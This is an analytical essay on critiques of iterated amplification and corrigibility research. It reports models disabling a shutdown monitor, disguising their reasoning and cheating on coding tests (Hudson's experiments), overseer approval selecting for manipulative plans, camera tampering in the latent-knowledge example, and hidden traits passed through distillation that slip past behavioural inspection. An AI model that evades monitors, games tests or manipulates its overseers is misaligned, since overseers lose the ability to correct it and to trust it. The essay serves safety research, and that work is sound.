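Langlois made a similar argument in a second part of his prize-winning comment on *Prize for probable problems*. He thought H would be tempted to use the helpers to search over actions, repeatedly asking what each would lead to and how good that would be. This fails if H misjudges some outcomes, so H needs careful rules, and Langlois doubted that they would be easier to write for iterated amplification than for any other design. If the final system is aligned with H, every system before it must also contain H's values in some form. A proof that distillation preserves those values implicitly would probably suggest a way to distil them explicitly, directly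 from H, and then train a powerful agent on them.

A commenter objected that A[1] may be far too weak to learn H's values and is supposed to learn only corrigibility. Langlois answered that one could call corrigibility a value of H's and make the same argument. Another reply, which seems more damaging to his case, was that amplification is indeed unnecessary if someone can produce a fast aligned system without the amplified group as a model, but that Langlois had not shown that anyone can.

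Armstrong's version has a similar gap. According to Hudson (2025) in *Corrigibility Transformation*, one reason developers may need to change an AI's goal is that the AI may fail to learn a goal they specified correctly. So even with a correct account of human values, people would still need a training method that reliably produces a system with those values, and iterated amplification might be part of that method.

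Armstrong conceded that the scheme could also help people find the account in the first place. He said he would have written a very different post if people had presented the method that way. The commenter who had been working with Ought replied that this was one of the main ideas there. Amplification could improve human reasoning about AI safety even if it never became a safe AI itself. A less friendly commenter noted that a method which leaves all questions of value to its operators will help build powerful AI for any purpose, including bad ones.

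Armstrong ended with what he called "a partial vindication scenario". In earlier work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, he had asked what such a system could do safely and what it could do usefully, and had worked on both questions until he found uses that were both. Partial progress on extracting human values might likewise make new methods possible, possibly including a much-changed variant of iterated amplification. The fourth criticism is therefore weaker than its summary suggests. It applies to people who expect the scheme to avoid the problem of human values altogether, and much less to those who would use it to work on that problem.

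### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano later worked on something close to Armstrong's problem of informative summaries. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The model has information about the tampering, which it needed to predict the picture, but the picture doesn't show the tampering. The problem is to get the model to report such facts.

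Christiano's test of asking the AI what it is trying to achieve depends on a reliable way to find out what the AI knows. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model knows is still some variation on asking it, and people have no surefire way to learn what it knows that they don't.

A solution would help the king a lot. H could ask whether a summary omitted anything that would change the decision, or whether different wording would have changed H's choice, and could trust the reply. But this works only where the model has a definite answer. In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano argued that success in only the most "straightforward" cases would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. In those cases there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe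 it to a person. A tampered camera is such a case, but the question of what the billionaire should value in a charity probably isn't. If Armstrong is right that such preferences are underdefined, the model may have no hidden fact to report.

### Corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much corrigibility should include. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a broad version of it to be an AI's only goal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, he proposed giving the AI no moral values, because any other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. He called his plan extremely dangerous and said that essentially no empirical work had followed from it. Anthropic, by contrast, wants its model to have values, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

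*Simplifying Corrigibility* recommends cutting the concept down to a bare minimum and solving that, which is the opposite of Harms's approach. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is about as narrow. It requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, and sets aside the older requirement that they not deceive people. Narrowing the problem this way makes it easier to state, but leaves out much of what H needs, because H depends on the helpers for information.

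Hudson has a method for making an AI accept changes to its goal. The AI first gets a free option to refuse any update, so it has no reason to spend effort on blocking updates in other ways. The new goal then scores each action as if the AI had refused, whether it did or not, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward = (value of the action under the old goal, if the AI refuses updates) + δ if it accepts

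The AI gains nothing by refusing and loses δ, so it does its old job and accepts correction.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time without the new goal and 1% of the time with it. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, but the models still cheated about 92% of the time. The method made them accept correction but did not make them behave better, so somebody still has to notice the cheating and know what to ask for instead. Hudson relies on the AI's original goal to keep people informed, and leaves Dai's question of which moment's preferences the AI should follow to other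 researchers.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The weights ensure that the task never outranks safety. Nayebi defines low impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, which is at least a possible answer to the last problem on Armstrong's list. The definition of truthfulness is less helpful to the king, because the agent scores +1 if every sentence it utters is true and −1 otherwise. A valet who told the billionaire only true and flattering things about one grandnephew would therefore score +1.

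Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do harm and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. The proof that this particular agent benefits people assumes a vigilant human who switches it off whenever the evidence they have favours doing so. Armstrong's complaint was that H can't be relied on to do this.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that defer because they are unsure what people want. Such agents defer only while they treat human interventions as reasonably rational evidence about the right goal. If the human is irrational or the agent overconfident, the case for deferring weakens. An agent that agreed with Armstrong that H's preferences are contradictory and easy to manipulate would have less reason to obey H.

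Some people who have lost faith in Christiano's method still share his hope that an AI would refuse to manipulate its user. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) dismisses iterated amplification as a dead end but keeps the idea of an AI that does only what its overseer would approve of. The current human evaluates each plan before the AI acts on it, so a plan to brainwash the human would score badly even if the human would approve of it after being brainwashed. Since no person could inspect the billions of plans that an AI would consider, a learned imitation of the human has to evaluate them, and the imitation may be wrong. It would also struggle to evaluate any plan that the real human couldn't understand. The post offers no solution to either problem.

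## What repeated selection and small errors do over many rounds

A slightly faulty imitation of H might do no harm if developers used it only once. But iterated amplification uses each system to build the next, so a small fault has many chances to grow. Armstrong's third criticism is that this process could produce manipulative agents even if nobody intended to build them. He called these agents "ghosts in the machine" and described two ways they could arise.

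### How H's approval selects for manipulation

Suppose H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, and their plans differ because the copies start with different information or random seeds. As soon as H sees a plan worth accepting, H stops the other copies. This sensibly saves time, but developers then train A[n+1] to reproduce the result, which makes A[n+1] a program for finding something H will accept as fast as possible. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong guessed that after "just a few more levels" of this, the systems would be extremely good at manipulating H, by which point H would have only corrupted tools for finding the problem.

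An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1% of A[0]'s plans are manipulative and H accepts them three times as often as honest ones. Each new system then produces the two kinds of plan in the proportions that H accepted in the last round. Every round multiplies the odds of a manipulative plan by three:

odds after n rounds = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

The share of manipulative plans rises to 3% after one round, 8% after two, 21% after three, 45% after four and 71% after five. A smaller advantage only delays this rise. If H accepted manipulative plans just 10% more often than honest ones, manipulative plans would still make up half of the total after about 48 rounds.

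The initial share of manipulative plans also matters. If A[0] produces none and training never adds any, selection cannot make them more common, which is roughly the situation Christiano hopes to create. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses a related process in which a model's owner and its users repeatedly choose which outputs the model will learn from. It proves that no process of the kind it models can at once preserve diversity, give both groups equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point.

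H could look for manipulative plans and reject them. Armstrong answered that this rewards plans that look honest, and that a corrupted system may find it easier than an honest one to appear "more saintly than the saints". How much the check helps depends on whether it misses plans at random or always misses the same kind. If it has a 90% chance of catching any given manipulative plan, H accepts manipulative plans only 0.3 times as often as honest ones, and their share shrinks. But if it always catches 90% of them and never catches the rest, because it can't recognise their kind, the undetected plans grow from 0.1% of all plans to 69% after seven rounds. The check then delays the growth of manipulative plans by about two rounds.

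Armstrong thought the same would happen with tests for alignment. Unless the test is perfect, using it repeatedly produces systems that are good at passing it.

### When H tries to influence later overseers

In Armstrong's second route, the manipulation starts with H. Armstrong imagines himself as H in an early round, satisfied that he can handle his own contradictory values at that level. He doesn't trust whoever will direct the much more powerful later systems, or thinks they won't appreciate the details of his task. So he asks his copies of A[n] which phrases would sway a later H, and which tasks to rush or delay. He can test the answers on himself or on the imitation of H inside an existing system. Developers then distil this work into A[n+1], which has learned to manipulate people in pursuit of a goal.

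H need not be selfish to do this and might consider it a duty. Armstrong also imagined a case in which the systems' reports threaten H's faith or politics, and H wants to make sure that no later H gives up those beliefs.

This route seems easier to guard against, because H has to ask for the manipulation and somebody could read the requests. The commenter who had been working with Ought liked the scheme partly because it divides work into tasks that people can understand and inspect, but admitted that this "gets messy" after distillation.

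### Errors that a vote can't catch

Armstrong said people could easily patch both routes. Luca Rade, in an entry for *Prize for probable problems*, assumed they had. Rade granted that the human overseers are honest and can't be manipulated, that the systems can't coordinate, and that developers can prevent a system from behaving well in training and catastrophically afterwards. Rade also granted that "reliability amplification" works as intended. This technique has several copies vote on each answer to keep one copy's mistake from spreading.

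Rade still expected the scheme to fail. When A[n+1] learns from H and the copies, it has access to their behavior but not to the memories behind H's decisions, so it attributes those decisions to the information it has. It therefore learns to behave corrigibly without learning the concept of corrigibility. Its approximation of corrigibility may be extremely good, but it has small hidden errors that show up when circumstances change.

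Voting reduces independent errors but doesn't remove an error that every copy shares. If three copies each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistake together, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. In the next round, thousands of copies reproduce the undetected error in different forms, and distillation passes these on. Later generations can therefore drift away from what H originally meant, even though the vote keeps each generation close to the one before.

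Rade's argument also relies on a shortage of training data and on a changing world, in which rules that once predicted the results of an action stop working. Rade treated the argument as needing all the problems together, so solving any one of them would weaken it. The weakest part is probably the claim that a system can learn corrigibility only from H's behaviour. A current language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before it learns from any of H's decisions, and much of that writing explains what it means to help someone.

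### How errors compound, and what repair changes

Armstrong and Rade both compared the process to a random walk. Armstrong wrote that the scheme takes "a random walk in the space of minds", in which imperfect local criteria define each step, and he saw no reason to expect it to end anywhere good. Rade described a walk with thousands of extremely small steps per round.

Armstrong's first route is worse than a random walk, because selection for H's approval pushes in one direction. After 100 random steps, a walker is typically about 10 step lengths from the start, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A walker who always goes the same way ends up 100 step lengths away. But if Christiano was right that corrigible systems tend to correct themselves, the system would keep returning to safe behavior.

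A commenter on Armstrong's September post about alignment induction supposed that each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment. The chance that alignment survives n rounds is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 98% after 20 rounds, 90% after 100 and 37% after 1,000. Nobody knows how many rounds the scheme would need. In the doubling calculation under Cotra's summary, 20 rounds were enough to imitate a million people, but only if everything worked perfectly.

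The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. Independence is doubtful because every round uses much the same method. In the extreme case where the method either always works or always fails, the whole chain has the same 99.9% chance of success as the first round.

The failure rate could also change from round to round. A commenter on Christiano's prize post pointed out that an endless chain can still be likely to stay safe if the rate falls fast enough. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every round, the chain has about a 99.8% chance of never failing. But the commenter expected the rate to rise instead, since later systems face questions that earlier ones never trained on.

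Repair changes the result much more. Suppose a sound system has a 0.1% chance of failing in each round, and a failed one has a 5% chance of becoming sound again. In the long run, the number of failures must balance the number of repairs, so the share of sound rounds is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98%

Without repair, this share would eventually fall to zero. Even with repair, a failure lasts 20 rounds on average. That may be acceptable if a faulty system only gives worse advice, but not if it can do permanent harm in one round. Repair may also become harder as the systems improve. If the chance of repair fell to 0.1%, only half the rounds would be sound.

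Repairing faults also requires a standard for recognising them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of the scheme in which H, with access to the current model, inspects that model whenever the training target changes. This should catch faults that H can see, but H depends on the model for information and may miss any fault that also affects that information. Developers could keep an old system as an independent judge, though it may be too weak to understand the new one. If they update the judge using outputs selected earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots, according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026). H is the only part of the scheme that stays the same throughout, but Armstrong considered H's values too contradictory and incomplete to serve as a standard.

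### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote down similar doubts on 16 March 2018, before Armstrong's post appeared. He published them that May in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky asked how a crowd of aligned helpers, each working for a day on a fragment of a problem, could form an aligned whole. Good people could carry out a computer's operations by hand, following rules for writing symbols, and so run a dangerous AI that none of them understood. His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical technique for training neural networks. Helpers who can learn only algebra in a day would have to invent it together. If none of them understood it, none could tell whether the group was using it for good or evil.

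Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures and isn't "a thing that magically happens", a point he also made to Dai. His plan was to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat. Shah's newsletter summarised the reason for optimism as "no optimization pressure to be unaligned".

When a commenter attacked this as willful blindness, Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal, and that he had not claimed to have done it. He named three sources of pressure that he was still struggling with:

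- Humans in the group may deliberately use powerful optimisation to stay competitive.
- Some patterns may spread through the group better than others.
- The human's own behaviour may sometimes turn to the pursuit of harmful goals.

The second is close to Armstrong's first route, and the third is close to his second. Christiano and Armstrong therefore agreed that such pressures exist. They disagreed only slightly about the prospects of removing them, since Armstrong was fairly optimistic about internal agents too.

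Yudkowsky also asked how quickly small errors would make imitation unsafe. He was most interested in Christiano's idea because he thought an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person. But an imitation that merely fools human judges could also do anything that humans can't detect. Humans can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, for example, but checking that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send phone signals is much harder. The scheme then imitates groups of imperfect imitations.

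Christiano also expected the copies to be imperfect, but he hoped they could be much less intelligent than the original and make many mistakes without becoming misaligned. This required a smarter overseer with insight into how the weaker system thinks, and techniques for finding the situations in which a system is likely to fail. Christiano said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

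The second requirement is especially difficult. Systems receive new kinds of questions as they improve, so developers can't test today's system on the questions it will face later. Someone replying to the commenter who wrote about falling failure rates agreed that the scheme has to "get a guarantee on a distribution that you can't sample from". They called this "clearly pretty hard" but said it looked significantly easier than the full problem.

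Yudkowsky also described a Go-playing network that improves somewhat the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to start at the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then run the second network further and repeat the process. If the original network's judgement stops improving at some point, the whole series will stop improving too, because the process never uses the final score. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as necessary, but he believed humans would eventually reach good enough answers.

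He wanted to settle much of the disagreement with experiments. One defender of the scheme predicted in the comments that people could show within a year or two how to split up a task like Yudkowsky's. Two years later, the defender was happy with the progress but said it was "much slower than I had hoped".

### The experiments of 2018

The first published test of the training method was much simpler. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used five toy problems. One was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 64, and another was to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the item's position after 20 shuffles, the system can split the problem into two questions, first where the item is after 10 shuffles and then where an item starting from there would be after another 10.

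In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a hand-written program played H instead of a human. It split each question into easier ones and combined the answers. A second model learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could call the program less often. OpenAI explained that using a real person would introduce complications and that it planned to do so later.

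Iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that played H, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

The experiments also showed small errors passing from one level to the next. The trained system was always less accurate than the group it was imitating. The group was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the system was on questions one level shallower, because the group needed several correct answers at once.

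These errors didn't get out of control, but the tasks made them unusually easy to contain. The program always received correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item. When other answers were inconsistent, it could return a question mark instead of guessing. It also had no preferences that anyone could manipulate. The results are good evidence that the training can be stable without an external score, but they don't test either of Armstrong's routes.

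### What distillation passes on

Armstrong had few worries about distillation, but later research found that it can transmit more than developers intend. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too.

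Researchers disagree about the limits of this effect. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only some animals in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B. Their attempts to pass traits between unrelated models mostly failed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added weights, and the effect disappeared in its experiments when the whole model was trained. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share their initial weights, training data, size or architecture, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent between models with a common origin. Successive systems in Christiano's scheme would probably have a common origin.

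In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten rounds of distillation. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and used each to start a chain. In every round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences generated by the previous model. When asked to choose an animal, the three starting models mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one round and 21.1% after ten, while the original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The hidden trait therefore faded slowly instead of growing. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the rates may not be typical.

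Vo and colleagues' other finding is more worrying for anyone who hopes to repair faults. When they removed the standard instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the researchers could still detect the trait by measuring the models' internal activity. They then took the internal difference between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original. Under the same conditions, the original now mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers. An inspector who looked only at behaviour could have declared the tenth generation free of the trait. The internal measurement required the teachers for comparison, and an inspector looking for an unknown fault would not have them.

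Repeated training can also damage a model in more obvious ways. *Break Step* (2026) reports that five of eight models drifted slowly over three generations of training on their own outputs, which is consistent with errors building up. The other three became incoherent. By the third generation, 93% of one model's samples contained long runs of symbols.

Nobody in these chains chose the outputs they preferred, which is what drives Armstrong's first route. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of such choices. When each model only imitated its predecessor's outputs, traits such as sycophancy mostly faded or stayed the same, and in the rare cases where they grew, the models usually became less coherent. But traits could reliably grow when the same model was repeatedly trained to prefer its own outputs. This growth disappeared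 when each cycle started again from the original model.

For iterated amplification, this suggests that developers should distil by imitation and start each round from a fresh model. The 2018 experiments used imitation but trained one system continuously. Christiano and his co-authors also expected that in many important applications they would train the system to maximise a reward learned from the group's judgements. That would bring back the selection for approval that Armstrong warned about.
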